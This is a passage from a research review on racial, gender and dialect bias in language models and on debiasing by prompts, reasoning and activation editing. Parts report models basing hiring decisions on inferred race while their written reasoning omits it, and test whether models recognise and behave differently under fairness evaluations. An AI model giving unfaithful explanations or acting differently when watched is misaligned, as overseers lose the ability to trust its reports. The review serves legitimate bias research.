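In a small pilot with GPT-4, Bai and colleagues also tried a debiasing prompt that instructed the model to treat people equally regardless of race, religion, gender identity, age and several other traits. The average association score fell 40%, from 0.40 to 0.24.

A fairness instruction can therefore weaken implicit associations, but this one reduced the average score by less than half. The pilot tested one model and one wording, and the researchers didn't report whether the instruction changed the matching decisions. If the pairings mostly reflect how GPT-4 interpreted the task, the instruction may have been only a cue that someone would object to a stereotyped list.

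### Reasoning before pairing the words

Apsel and Jones ran the 15 tests 50 times on each model, with and without reasoning. Reasoning first had a larger effect in some models.

| Model | How they added reasoning | Score without | Score with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | Switched to a reasoning model | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Changed a setting | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Changed a setting | 0.52 | 0.49 |
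| Llama 3.3 70B | Asked for it in the prompt | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Claude's result is the clearest evidence that reasoning helps, because its score fell by 69% when the researchers changed only the reasoning setting. OpenAI's score fell by about as much, but the comparison was between two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so reasoning may not account for the whole drop. Chain-of-thought prompting made no difference to Llama's score, which is the most relevant result for someone who can change only the prompt. With just one model, though, we can't tell whether the prompt or the model was responsible.

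The scores fell most for the association between race and guilt, and next most for the one between gender and careers. They hardly changed for skin tone or weight. Apsel and Jones point out that "dark", "light", "fat" and "thin" have many uses unrelated to people, so a model may not associate those lists with a social stereotype.

Reasoning also did not weaken the associations of words such as "cause" and "restore". If it had made models rely less on word patterns in general, those scores should have fallen too. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning instead brings in values from the models' training, which discouraged racism and sexism but would not have needed to discourage linking "cause" with damage. They didn't analyse the models' written reasoning, which might have shown whether a model identified the stereotype and deliberately balanced its list. A model that did so might still make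 a biased decision when the stereotype was harder to detect. Apsel and Jones accept that lower scores may not carry over to other tasks.

### Asking "could you be wrong?"

ChatGPT offered to revise its list for Sara and John when Hills asked "could you be wrong?" The original list scores the maximum of 1. Hills reports comparable results with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

Hills didn't calculate a bias score or report a revised list, so his demonstration doesn't measure an effect. ChatGPT's statement that it had followed stereotypes is weak evidence, because its replies in his other two examples, about a fictional disease and about whether too much choice makes people unhappy, also began by acknowledging that it could be wrong. It might give the same reply about a balanced list. A proper test would involve requesting and scoring a second list, and putting the same question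 to models whose first list showed no bias.

Bai and colleagues checked GPT-4's answers with OpenAI's moderation tool, which looks for content such as hate, harassment and violence, not for stereotypes. The tool flagged very few answers, and they concluded that the model largely failed to detect its own bias. Hills's demonstration helps to explain this result, because ChatGPT named the stereotype as soon as Hills asked whether it could be wrong.

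### Reasoning before a decision

When models made decisions about people, reasoning first removed some differences by sex or race but created many more. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters on up to 5,000 real records from each of three datasets. They asked the models whether a person earned more than $50,000, would commit another crime within two years, or would miss a credit card payment. Each record appeared in two versions that differed only in the stated sex or race and any matching pronouns. The models answered each version once with their usual reasoning and once with it switched off.

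| | Same answer for both versions, with reasoning | Different answers, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer for both versions, without reasoning | 37,208 | 3,508 |
| Different answers, without reasoning | 620 | 68 |

Reasoning removed 620 of the 688 differences that existed without it, or 90%. But it created 3,508 new ones, so the flip rate rose from 1.7% to 8.6%, with increases for every model on every question. In the pairs with new differences, the average gap between the two versions' probabilities of a "yes" grew from 2 percentage points to 84.

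Pan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes a model more confident in whichever answer it is leaning towards. If it leans towards opposite answers for the two versions of a person, reasoning turns a tiny difference into a firm disagreement between the answers.

Part of the increase is less worrying because some models gave almost everyone the same answer when they didn't reason first. QwQ-32B, for example, said "no" to both versions in 4,981 of the 5,000 pairs about crime. With reasoning, it said "yes" to about half of the people, which gave it more opportunities to treat two versions of the same person differently.

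The new differences also may not all come from sex or race. Random sampling can't explain them, because the models always output their most probable next word. But changing one word in a profile can alter a long chain of reasoning, whatever the word means. The researchers could measure this effect by changing an irrelevant word, such as "person" to "individual", and counting how often the answer changes.

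The direction of the changes suggests that both instability and bias played a part. In 1,638 of the new differences, the models answered "yes" only for the male or white version, and in 1,870 only for the female or non-white one, a nearly even split. All three models were nearly balanced on the income question. On the crime question, however, QwQ-32B predicted a new offence for only the non-white version in 269 of the new differences and for only the white version in 82, a split too uneven for random instability to explain.

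### Where the pairings and the decisions agree

The results for pairings and decisions conflict less than they seem to, because stereotyped and reversed pairings cancel out in the association score, while the flip rate counts every difference. The group gap is a fairer comparison for the association score. Pan and colleagues found that reasoning changed this gap by at most about 3.5 percentage points. The gap grew in four of the nine combinations of model and question, shrank in four and stayed the same in one.

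In both kinds of test, then, the effect of reasoning on average bias depends on the model, as it did with chain-of-thought prompting in ImplicitBBQ and reasoning first in hiring. Both also provide little evidence that simply asking for reasoning in the prompt reduces bias. Doing so left Llama 3.3 70B's associations unchanged. When Pan and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B to reason before deciding, the prompt removed 82 differences and created 614. None of these prompts asked the model to reason about fairness, which might work better.

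Reasoning greatly improved the word pairings of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Pan and colleagues found no similar improvement in decisions, but they tested neither company's models. Claude Opus 4.1 would be a good model for comparing the two tasks directly, because its reasoning can be turned on and off. If reasoning reduced its association score by 69% but left the gap between groups in its hiring decisions unchanged, the score would be a poor guide to whether an employer should pay for the extra reasoning.

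## Dialect as a signal of race

An employer can delete an applicant's name from a cover letter but not their dialect, which affects grammar, vocabulary and spelling throughout. In African American English (which some researchers call AAVE), "he be working" means that he works regularly, and "finna" means "about to". A model could rewrite the letter in standard English, but the employer would then be judging the model's words instead of the applicant's.

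An instruction to ignore race may not help when an applicant's letter is written in dialect, because the letter never mentions race. A model could treat the dialect as bad grammar and mark the applicant down while still following the instruction. An instruction about dialect addresses the problem more directly, but the model then has to separate how the applicant speaks from how well they write, and some employers have good reason to judge writing quality.

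### The same tweet in two dialects

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted a method from linguistics in which people hear the same content in two dialects and judge the speakers. The study used 2,019 tweets in African American English and a standard English translation of each. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each version into a sentence such as "a person who says this tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". They also ran the test on unpaired tweets, which differ in topic as well as dialect, and got similar results overall.

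The 12 models, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, linked African American English with more negative adjectives and less prestigious jobs. They linked it most strongly with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and standard English with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist.

In two hypothetical trials, the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. These figures are more a measure of the association between dialect and harsher judgments than a prediction of verdicts, since no court would decide a case on a tweet and 10 of the 12 models were older and not trained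 on human feedback.

A general dislike of non-standard writing doesn't fully explain the results. Hofmann and colleagues tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with random errors, but neither accounted for the stereotypes. Tweets with more features of African American English produced stronger stereotypes.

The researchers compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was, to see whether this training reduced bias. They rated the adjectives each model chose from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named African Americans, the average rating rose from 0.22 to 1.05. When only the dialect signalled race, it rose from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could be due to chance. This was an important early sign that a model can improve on explicit cues without improving on implicit ones. But the researchers compared only one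 pair of models, both now several years old, and tested no debiasing prompts.

### A stated race or a line of dialect

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared explicit statements of identity with dialect in newer models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. They tested how the models treat their user rather than how they judge a third person. The models completed 2,219 sentence fragments from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In the explicit version, the user said he was a Black, White or Singaporean man and a sales executive. In the implicit version, he gave no profile but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singlish (Singaporean English) or standard English.

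Qwen never refused. The table shows how often Gemma failed to complete the sentence.

| Group | Race or nationality stated | Signalled only by the instruction's dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 28.9% | 5.4% |
| White | 20.7% | 4.5% (standard English) |
| Singaporean | 18.8% | 0.8% |

The standard English row suggests that most of the drop from the first column to the second comes from leaving out the profile. Gemma also failed far less often for a user who wrote in standard English and gave no profile, and African American English led to slightly more failures than standard English. Haq and Saldías instead call the drop a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets around the model's safety training.

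The gaps between groups are more informative, and by this measure the explicit cue produced much more bias. Stating that the user was Black instead of White added 8.2 points to the failure rate, while writing in African American English instead of standard English added 0.9.

Only 38 of the 1,743 failures were refusals, and most of the others were requests for the full prompt or more context. Such a request is a reasonable reply to a fragment like "Anarchism in Algeria mainly concerns the history of", but the incomplete prompts don't explain why Gemma replied this way more often when the user was Black.

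The other differences were tiny. Answers for a user who said he was Black were 0.008 less similar to the Wikipedia text than answers for one who said he was White, on a measure where typical answers scored about 0.88. When only the dialect differed, the difference was 0.003. The models' answers were slightly less negative in tone when the user said he was Black than when he said he was White, but slightly more negative when he wrote in African American English than in standard English.

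These results may understate the effect of real dialect. Only the instruction was in dialect, and the researchers wrote it with a language model's help instead of taking it from speakers of the dialect. The printed version includes "hit with a me a quick lil'", which looks like a mistake rather than a feature of any dialect.

### When naming the dialect increases the bias

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) report a result in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* that seems to conflict with both of these studies. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini (the paper's name for it) to rate the tweets in Hofmann and colleagues' 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and articulation. The models rated the tweets either one at a time or in pairs, and the prompt either named each tweet's dialect or left it out.

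Bias was generally larger when the models compared two tweets. In the paired ratings, DeepSeek gave standard English tweets an average articulation score of 3.31 and the African American English versions 1.83. The models in Rozado's hiring study likewise showed a clear gender preference only when they compared two CVs. The order of the tweets could explain part of the effect in the dialect comparisons, because the printed prompt with dialect labels puts the standard English tweet first.

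Naming the dialect increased the bias further for DeepSeek and GPT-4.0-mini, but only in the paired ratings. When the models rated one tweet at a time, naming the dialect reduced the bias for DeepSeek and Llama. These results don't support the claim in the paper's discussion that naming the dialect intensifies bias across all models and traits.

### Why the results differ

Kondapally and colleagues present their finding as contrary to that of Hofmann and colleagues, but the explicit cues in one study named a race, and those in the other named a dialect.

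| Study | What the explicit version states | What the model does | Effect of stating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | Race, with no text in dialect | Describes a person | More favourable descriptions |
| Haq and Saldías | The user's race, in standard English | Completes a sentence for the user | More failures to answer |
| Kondapally and colleagues, one tweet | The dialect, with the tweet still in it | Rates the tweet | Less bias in two of three models |
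| Kondapally and colleagues, two tweets | The dialect, with the tweets still in it | Compares the tweets | More bias in two of three models |

The first two results fit the idea that naming a race makes models more cautious. Caution leads to polite adjectives when a model describes Black people, but to worse service when a Black user asks a question. The word "AAVE" may not trigger the same caution. Kondapally and colleagues avoided linking the dialects to demographic groups in their prompts, so a model that had learned not to insult Black people could still treat the label as a description of the writing.

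Comparing a tweet labelled as standard English with one labelled as AAVE may also have led the models to rate "articulation" or "sophistication" by closeness to formal English. These traits had some of the largest gaps, while determination, which has little to do with formality, had one of the smallest. However, the models also rated the AAVE tweets lower for intelligence, which is harder to explain as a judgment of style.

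Nobody has tested these explanations directly. A researcher could show models the same tweets with no label, with the dialect labeled, or with the writer's race labeled, and have the models rate them singly and in pairs, with and without a debiasing prompt. If only the dialect label increased the bias, the choice of label would explain the conflict.

### Telling a model to disregard dialect

Kondapally and colleagues also tried a debiasing prompt on Llama 3.1 8B. It told the model that different dialects can express the same meaning and that dialect should not influence its ratings. They report that the prompt reduced bias in most cases, but that its effect varied between runs. The paper is inconsistent about where the prompt helped. The main text says that it reduced bias in the paired ratings, while a figure caption says that the changes were small and mixed and that improvements on single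 tweets did not consistently carry over to pairs.

Llama's ratings were unstable even without the prompt. Depending on the trait and dialect, it gave the same score in all five runs for only 5% to 27% of tweets. It also refused to rate about 40% of single tweets. An instruction that seems unreliable on Llama might work more consistently on another model.

For comparison, they fine-tuned Llama, which means they trained it further on examples. They trained it to give both versions of each tweet the score it had originally given the standard English version. The researchers consider this more predictable than prompting, but its results were mixed too. For single tweets, it reduced the gap on about half of the traits. For pairs, it reduced the gap on four traits and increased it on eight. They report that the prompt sometimes did better, so these results give an employer little reason to pay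 for fine-tuning.

The printed debiasing prompts don't identify any particular tweet's dialect, so the experiment can't show whether the instruction works better when the dialect is explicit.

### Roles, reasoning and a second opinion

In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of reducing dialect bias in small models. They wrote 15 pairs of sentences and asked the models for adjectives, jobs, names and judgments about each writer. The first approach was a role prompt that told the model it was an unbiased linguistic analyst and should ignore dialect and stereotypes. The second was a chain-of-thought prompt that asked the model to check whether it was judging what the person said or how they said it. In the third, one model wrote an answer, a second looked for stereotypes and unsupported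 assumptions, and a third revised it.

Another language model scored every answer for bias from 1 to 10. The table shows how much higher the average score was for African American English than for standard English.

| Model | No debiasing prompt | Role prompt | Chain-of-thought | Critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.19 | 1.47 | 1.95 | 0.51 |
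| Phi-4 Mini | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 | −0.04 |

Both single prompts cut Claude's gap by about two thirds, so an instruction can reduce bias from dialect. Neither prompt helped Llama or Phi. Phi had little bias to remove, and its small increases could easily be due to chance.

Llama's answers about trust, which don't depend on the judge's scores, show the same pattern. Without a debiasing prompt, Llama said it would trust 11 of the 15 writers of standard English with an important task, and 7 of the 15 writers of African American English. With the role prompt, the figures were 11 and 4. The gap was much larger, at 14 and 2, with the chain-of-thought prompt, which asked Llama to think about whether dialect was affecting its judgment.

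Claude's results improved with chain-of-thought prompting partly because it sometimes declined to choose adjectives or names, which is sensible when the only evidence is one sentence. The role prompt produced a change that would be more useful to an employer. When Claude had to choose between software engineer and janitor, it chose software engineer for 6 of the 15 writers of African American English, up from 1.

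Critique and revision gave the smallest gap in all three models, and is the most promising option here for an employer who can afford the extra model calls. But the test used only 15 pairs, and some barely differ. In one, the only change is from "doing" to "doin", and even the standard version contains "ain't". The judge is itself a language model, so it may have its own stereotypes about dialect.

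### Instructions and changes inside the model

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested debiasing prompts on real tweets and larger models. The researchers collected 17,479 tweets in African American English and had a model translate them into standard English and then back. Six open-weight models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, labelled each version as positive, negative or neutral.

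Among tweets whose label stayed the same after translation back into African American English, between 13% and 48% got a different label in standard English, depending on the model. The 13% for Gemma 3 27B is good evidence of a dialect effect, because the published rates imply that Gemma gave the two African American English versions different labels only about 3% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B, at 48%, also gave those two versions different labels almost half the time, so much of its figure could be instability unrelated to dialect.

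In a second test, the models read the start of a tweet and chose between an ending in African American English and one in standard English. When the start was in African American English, they chose the matching ending only 30% to 44% of the time. Fine-tuning raised this rate by 6 to 12 percentage points. Activation steering, which alters a model's activations while it processes the text, raised it by 18 to 24 points.

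A debiasing instruction and few-shot prompting both did worse than steering on every measure of bias, but the comparison was unfair to the instruction. The instruction was to treat the two dialects as equivalent and consider only the meaning, whereas the test gave credit for choosing the ending in the matching dialect. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would have had no reason to prefer either ending. The few-shot examples showed matching endings as the correct answers, so the weaker results of few-shot prompting are better evidence against prompting.

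Even so, continuing a tweet in the right dialect is a different task from judging its writer fairly. An employer would learn more from a test that compared a model's hiring decisions on the same cover letter in both dialects, with a prompt to disregard dialect.

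## Why instructions reach some biases and not others

A prompt that told models to ignore dialect cut Claude Haiku 4.5's bias by two thirds but increased Llama 3.2's. Similar instructions nearly eliminated Claude 2's bias in short scenarios, yet left gaps of up to 15 points when later models screened résumés. There are four main explanations for results like these:

- Training has made models cautious around words for race, religion and other groups, so a hint that avoids those words doesn't trigger the caution.
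- Models infer identity from hints and let it affect their decisions without mentioning it.
- A model can't work out what it would have decided without knowing the person's identity, so it can't follow an instruction to decide that way.
- Part of the difference comes from the tests, which vary in format and in how much bias there was to remove.

All four explanations could be true at once, but they suggest different remedies. If hints of a trait fail to trigger caution, naming the trait in the prompt should help. If a model can't work out what it would have decided without knowing the person's identity, no wording will fully work, and the employer has to remove the identity instead.

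### Caution that hints do not trigger

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained to avoid racial bias does so only when it recognises that race is involved. They compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. They gave both versions two kinds of prompt. In the implicit prompts, the model paired "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". In the explicit prompts, it rated how strongly it agreed that black is related to revolver and white to wallet. They wrote 9,232 prompts about weapons, guilt and negative traits, and matched the two kinds for length, word order and phrasing.

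| Stereotyped answers | Before alignment training | After alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit prompts | 64.1% | 91.4% |

An unbiased model would score close to 0% on the explicit prompts and about 50% on the implicit ones, because the implicit prompts make it pair the negative word with one colour or the other. The training therefore removed most of the explicit bias but almost tripled the implicit score's distance from 50%.

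When the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the trained model's implicit score fell to 38.5%, so it leaned slightly against the stereotype. When the prompt made clear that "black" and "white" meant colours, the score was 93.6%, almost the same as when the prompt left their meaning open. This suggested that the trained model was reading the ambiguous words as colours.

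To check, Sun and colleagues looked at the activations of the smaller Llama 3 8B. A model processes text in a series of steps called layers, and activations are the numbers that each layer produces. The researchers copied the activations for "black" and "white" from a pairing prompt into a different prompt, which asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. They measured how much this raised the probability of "colour" and subtracted the rise in the probability of "race".

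In the trained model, the result was +0.188 for the ambiguous words and +0.189 when the original prompt had described them as colours, but −0.345 for names. The untrained model leaned only slightly towards race, with all three figures between −0.04 and −0.02. Alignment training seems to have made the model less likely to treat "black" and "white" as races unless the context made that meaning clear.

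If the model is biased because it doesn't represent race, making it do so should reduce the bias. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the trained 8B model's activations with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white" while it was pairing words. Its bias score fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The substitution worked best in early layers and did little after layer 18. They also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples that answered ambiguous questions about "black" and "white" with statements about race, which lowered the score to 42.4%.

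The substitution is a better test of the cause than the fine-tuning, because some of the fine-tuning examples described discrimination at work and may have taught the model caution as well as the words' meanings. The substitution removed a little over half of the excess above 50%, so much of the bias remains unexplained. The experiments also don't match, because the trained 8B model agreed with 61.1% of the explicit stereotypes and so never showed the contrast between low explicit and high implicit bias that made the 70B model interesting.

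It is also debatable whether pairing the colour black with a revolver is racial bias. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. The scores are alarming by that standard, but we can infer little from them about how the model would treat a Black applicant.

The result for names matters more here because a name is an implicit cue, yet it was enough to make the model cautious. Caution may depend on whether the model's activations represent a group, however the text conveys it. That would explain why a small model in ImplicitBBQ declined to answer a loaded question about "Mohammed" but gave the stereotyped answer about someone who prays five times a day. Vedula and colleagues found overcorrection on region with stated labels but not with hints, which also fits. Haq and Saldías likewise conclude that safety training relies too heavily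 on explicit keywords, though very few of the failures they counted were refusals.

However, group names don't always trigger caution. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to fill in a blank with one of several named groups. For caste, the models refused 8.7% of the time when the sentence was negative, such as one about being "polluted", and 1.0% of the time when it was positive, such as one about being "pure". For race, the rates were 13.6% and 3.4%. Every prompt named the groups, so the trigger seems to be a group's name together with an insult, which a request to screen a résumé doesn't contain.

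A lack of caution also can't explain the gaps in résumé screening. Karvonen and Marks used names to signal race, and all four of their instructions mentioned race, yet models still favoured Black candidates once the prompt included a page about the company.

### Editing the model's representation of race

To test whether models infer race and gender and use them despite the instructions, Karvonen and Marks changed the activations directly in the four open-weight models while keeping the instructions in the prompt.

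The activations at one point in the text form a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Karvonen and Marks ran each model on scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues and averaged the activations for two groups, such as Black people and white people. The difference between the two averages, after an adjustment for how much each number normally varies, gave them a direction for race. A new set of activations has a projection on this direction, which is how far along it the point lies. They then moved every projection to the midpoint between the two groups:

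new activations = old activations − (projection − midpoint) × direction

If the averages for the two groups have projections of 1 and 3, the midpoint is 2. The edit moves every candidate to that midpoint along the direction, subtracting 3 from a projection of 5 and adding 2 to a projection of 0. Anything the model represents in other directions stays the same. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender, at every layer and every token.

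Setting every projection to 0 would be simpler, but 0 may be far from any value the model normally produces. Setting them to 0 made the Gemma-3 models stop giving valid answers.

The midpoint edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to below 1. With instructions alone, the gaps reached 11.6 points. The edit also worked when the only cue was membership of a college's alumni network, so the models had probably inferred race from words such as "Howard".

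The next table shows what the edit cost. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic subjects.

| Model | MMLU score before | MMLU score after | Share accepted before, with company text | Share accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
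| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Two models lost very little general ability, but Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7 points. Without the company text, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes in acceptance mainly to the removal of bias, but that can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B's average acceptance rate. The model's race gap was 10.3 points, so raising White candidates to the level of Black candidates would have added only about 5 points to the average, and closing its smaller gender gap in the same way would have added less. The edit probably made this model more lenient with everyone, as some instructions do. Comparing the edited decisions with blinded ones would show whether the edit had brought the two closer together.

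An employer who uses a closed model can't make this edit, because it requires access to the activations. The developer could.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

If models use race and gender without mentioning them, reading their reasoning won't reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks looked for such mentions in the reasoning of Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason before answering. When they told it that more than 200 people had applied for 20 interviews, its acceptance rates were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates than for White and male ones. Changing only the name and pronouns flipped its decision on 63 résumés, and its reasoning didn't mention demographics for any of them.

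One of these résumés described about 20 years of IT work, mostly in the military. The candidate got an interview when named Tamika Williams, because the skills were "transferable", but was rejected when named Todd Baker, partly for having mainly government and military experience.

Some of the 63 flips may have been random, in which case there was no demographic reason to mention. But chance is unlikely to explain a 10-point gap in one direction, so at least some of the explanations must have left out something that affected the decision.

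Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for biases that models don't mention. They had a language model suggest details that might affect a decision, then compared decisions on each application with and without the detail. They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. They counted a bias as unmentioned if the model cited the detail as a reason in no more than 30% of the decisions that flipped. They found unmentioned race or gender biases in all seven models, usually of 2 to 6 percentage points.

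Models can also fail to mention explicit cues. When a loan application stated the person's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that flipped. This failure therefore can't explain why an instruction would work better on one kind of cue than the other.

Models differ in how often they mention demographic details. GPT-4.1 mentioned one detail related to race in 6% of its ordinary answers, and Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5%. One of Grok's answers described an applicant called Shanice as probably from an underrepresented minority "based on name". Such a statement is unusually direct evidence that a model infers race from names, and it gives auditors something to check. Grok's answers sometimes cited diversity as a point in the applicant's favour for university admissions, but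 called such details irrelevant for loans.

### When editing the activations fails

Other attempts to edit activations have gone less well. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) studied two very small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They gave each model a short profile with a name and a few qualifications and asked whether to admit or hire the person. The profile was a paragraph for Gemma and a bulleted list for Llama.

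One study searched for a set of directions, rather than a single one, that together carried race. Copying the set from one applicant to another had to change the decision in the same way as swapping their names. In Gemma, the best sets reproduced the effect of a new name about 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. So even a tiny model infers race from a name and retains that information.

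Nguyen and Tan then set every applicant's values in these directions to the average. Their bias score, which measures how much decisions about the same profile vary across four racial groups, fell by 57% for Gemma's admissions and 38% for its hiring. But the edit also reversed the admissions gap between White and Black applicants. Gemma admitted 62% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants before the edit, and 57.5% and 63% after it.

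The directions found in admissions also worked for hiring, where they reduced the bias score by 63%. They failed when the researchers gave Gemma the same admissions profile as a bulleted list. Its acceptance rate fell from 41% to 4%, so an edit that reduces bias with one prompt template may disrupt the model's decisions with another. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, the edit reduced bias no better than averaging all the activations at that layer, which also loses information about the applicants' qualifications.

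The next table shows how often Gemma, before any editing, admitted applicants when the prompt gave only a name and when it stated the race instead.

| Group | Race signalled by a name | Race stated |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 58% | 68% |
| Black | 50% | 57% |
| Latino | 52% | 71% |
| White | 62% | 19% |

Gemma favoured White applicants when it had to infer race from names, but strongly disfavoured them when the prompt stated their race. This supports the idea that models process explicit and implicit cues differently. An instruction that pushed Gemma towards Black applicants would have reduced the bias when race was inferred from names and increased it when race was stated.

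Karvonen and Marks knew of the poor transfer and deliberately took their directions from a different kind of text than the résumés they tested on. Their edit still worked, perhaps because they used larger models than Nguyen and Tan and edited every layer and token, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited only the last token at one layer. The experiments differ in too many ways to know which choice mattered.

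Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair on the Surface?*, found that removing the gender direction from the five layers where it was strongest could even increase bias in a model's output. They asked models for ten films or books that a person would like, given the person's past favourites and the statement "The user is a woman" or "The user is a man". They measured bias as the difference between the two lists, with 0 for identical lists and more weight on the top items.

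| Model and task | Difference between lists before the edit | Difference after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 0.381 | 0.588 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 0.400 | 0.499 |
| Qwen3-32B, films | 0.359 | 0.764 |

The edit had the intended effect inside the model. In Qwen3-32B, it reduced the difference between the activations for women and men by a factor of almost eight. However, the lists became much less alike.

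Lu and colleagues set the projection to 0, which had disabled Gemma-3 when Karvonen and Marks tried it. The edit may have made the models erratic, so that any small change in the prompt produced a different list. They could check this by comparing the lists from two prompts that differ only in an irrelevant word. Their measure shows that the two groups got different suggestions, but not whether either group's were worse.

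They report that a rewritten system prompt did better, reducing the difference between lists by about 5%. This is weak evidence for debiasing prompts. The researchers optimised the prompt for recommendation quality, without a fairness goal. They also assumed a 5% reduction when estimating some of their results, and the three rows they label as measured show almost exactly that reduction.

Even without an edit, the size of the change in a model's activations poorly predicted the change in its recommendations. Averaged over the six models, the correlation between the two was at most about 0.22 for every trait and item type. Finding race or gender in the activations does not show how much it affects the output.

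### No access to the blinded decision

An instruction to ignore race leaves the name in the prompt and relies on the model to cancel out the name's effect. To do this exactly, the model would have to correct by the amount the name changed its answer, which varies from case to case. Suppose a candidate's race adds 1.1 to the log-odds of a "yes" for one résumé and 0.2 for another. If the model subtracts 0.65 from both, the average bias is zero, but the first candidate still has an advantage of 0.45 and the second now has a disadvantage of 0.45.

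Christian and Mazor's results suggest that models don't know the right correction, since asking them for the decision they would have made without the information moved their answers further from that decision. Arcuschin and colleagues cite related evidence that models can't reliably find the smallest change to an input that would alter their own decision, and tend to change too much or too little.

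Nguyen and Tan's small models are an extreme example of bad correction. Both reacted to instructions, but neither corrected for race. Telling Gemma not to discriminate lowered its admission rate by 25 points and raised its bias score from 13.5 to 19.6. Adding that discrimination is illegal and unethical raised the score to 23.1. Under four other instructions, Gemma looked fair because it admitted fewer than 4% of applicants. Llama accepted almost everyone under most of the instructions.

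This explanation also accounts for why instructions work on tests such as BBQ. When the correct answer is "unknown" for everyone, a model can give it without estimating what it would have decided without the identity.

Christian and Mazor's work doesn't explain why the type of cue should matter, because all of their cues were explicit. It also doesn't explain why Cohen and colleagues' forceful instruction removed most of the location gap in freelance rates but hardly any of the age gap. A model may find some traits easier to disregard than others, even if it can never exactly reconstruct the decision it would have made without knowing them.

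### How much of the difference comes from the tests

An instruction that reduces explicit and implicit bias by the same proportion can still leave much more implicit bias if models start with more of it. This mainly explains the gap that remained in ImplicitBBQ, where the open-weight models' scores under the fairness instruction were close to what a 60% cut in both kinds of bias would have left.

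In decisions, models often show little bias even before they are given an instruction. When Huijzer and Chen used names, gender had a significant effect only for GPT-3.5 in Dutch, so in the other cases there was little gender bias for an instruction to remove.

Newer models may have even less bias from names. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated, approved or ranked people for jobs, loans and emergency care, and only the names signalled race and gender. After correction for multiple tests, none of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference. In hiring, applicants with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with White names on a five-point scale, and the gap in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 points. Being listed first improved a candidate's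 ranking by about twice as much as the largest demographic effect, though that difference could be due to chance.

These results need not conflict with Karvonen and Marks's. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, and the earlier models also showed almost no bias until Karvonen and Marks added company text. Testing the newer models with that text would show whether developers have fixed the problem or whether the bias remains but doesn't appear with short prompts.

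Vohra and Ravikiran also checked whether models behave better because they recognise a test. When the models ranked four copies of one profile under names from four racial groups, they always declared a tie, and they usually described the request as a test of fairness or bias. But they also tied copies that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and described those requests as fairness tests just as often. A tie is the sensible answer for otherwise identical profiles, so it can't show that a model is hiding a preference.

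The researchers therefore disguised the test by varying the candidates' qualifications and balancing them across racial groups. The models then mentioned fairness testing only 2% of the time, and still showed no clear racial preference. A larger follow-up ruled out a penalty of more than about 0.05 ranking places in hiring, but not in loans or emergency care.

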